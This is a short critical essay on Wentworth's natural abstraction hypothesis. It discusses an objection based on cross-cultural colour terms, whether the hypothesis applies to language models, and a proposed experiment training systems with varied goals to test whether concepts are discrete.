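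A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's post announcing his planned experiments, argued that the strong form is probably false because languages, cultures and academic fields have different abstractions, although human brains are nearly identical. Wentworth's version allows for much of this, since each group may use a different subset of the natural abstractions and can learn the rest. But speakers of different languages also divide the continuous colour spectrum in different places, which looks more like the continuous range of concepts that he says we should not find.

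People also disagree about whether language models are relevant. Wentworth thinks that anyone who tries to apply the theorems directly to them is probably deeply confused about natural abstractions, language and agency. He would rather finish the theory of agency before working out how to apply it. His caution is reasonable, because the theorems need well-chosen observables and it isn't obvious that words qualify. But Wentworth and Lorell cite similarities between trained networks as a sign of convergence. If those similarities support the hypothesis, the failures of vision and language models to agree on fine detail should count against it.

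A fair test of the natural abstraction hypothesis would train general-purpose systems in the same environment but give them very different goals. The experimenters would have to choose in advance a measure of general ability that doesn't depend on the systems' concepts. Otherwise a defender of the hypothesis could say that any system with alien concepts was not capable enough. The experimenters could also test whether concepts are discrete by changing the goal slightly from one system to the next. On Wentworth's view, the systems will draw on the same fixed set of concepts, adding some and dropping others as the goal changes. If the concepts instead shifted gradually with the goal, that would be strong evidence against his view.
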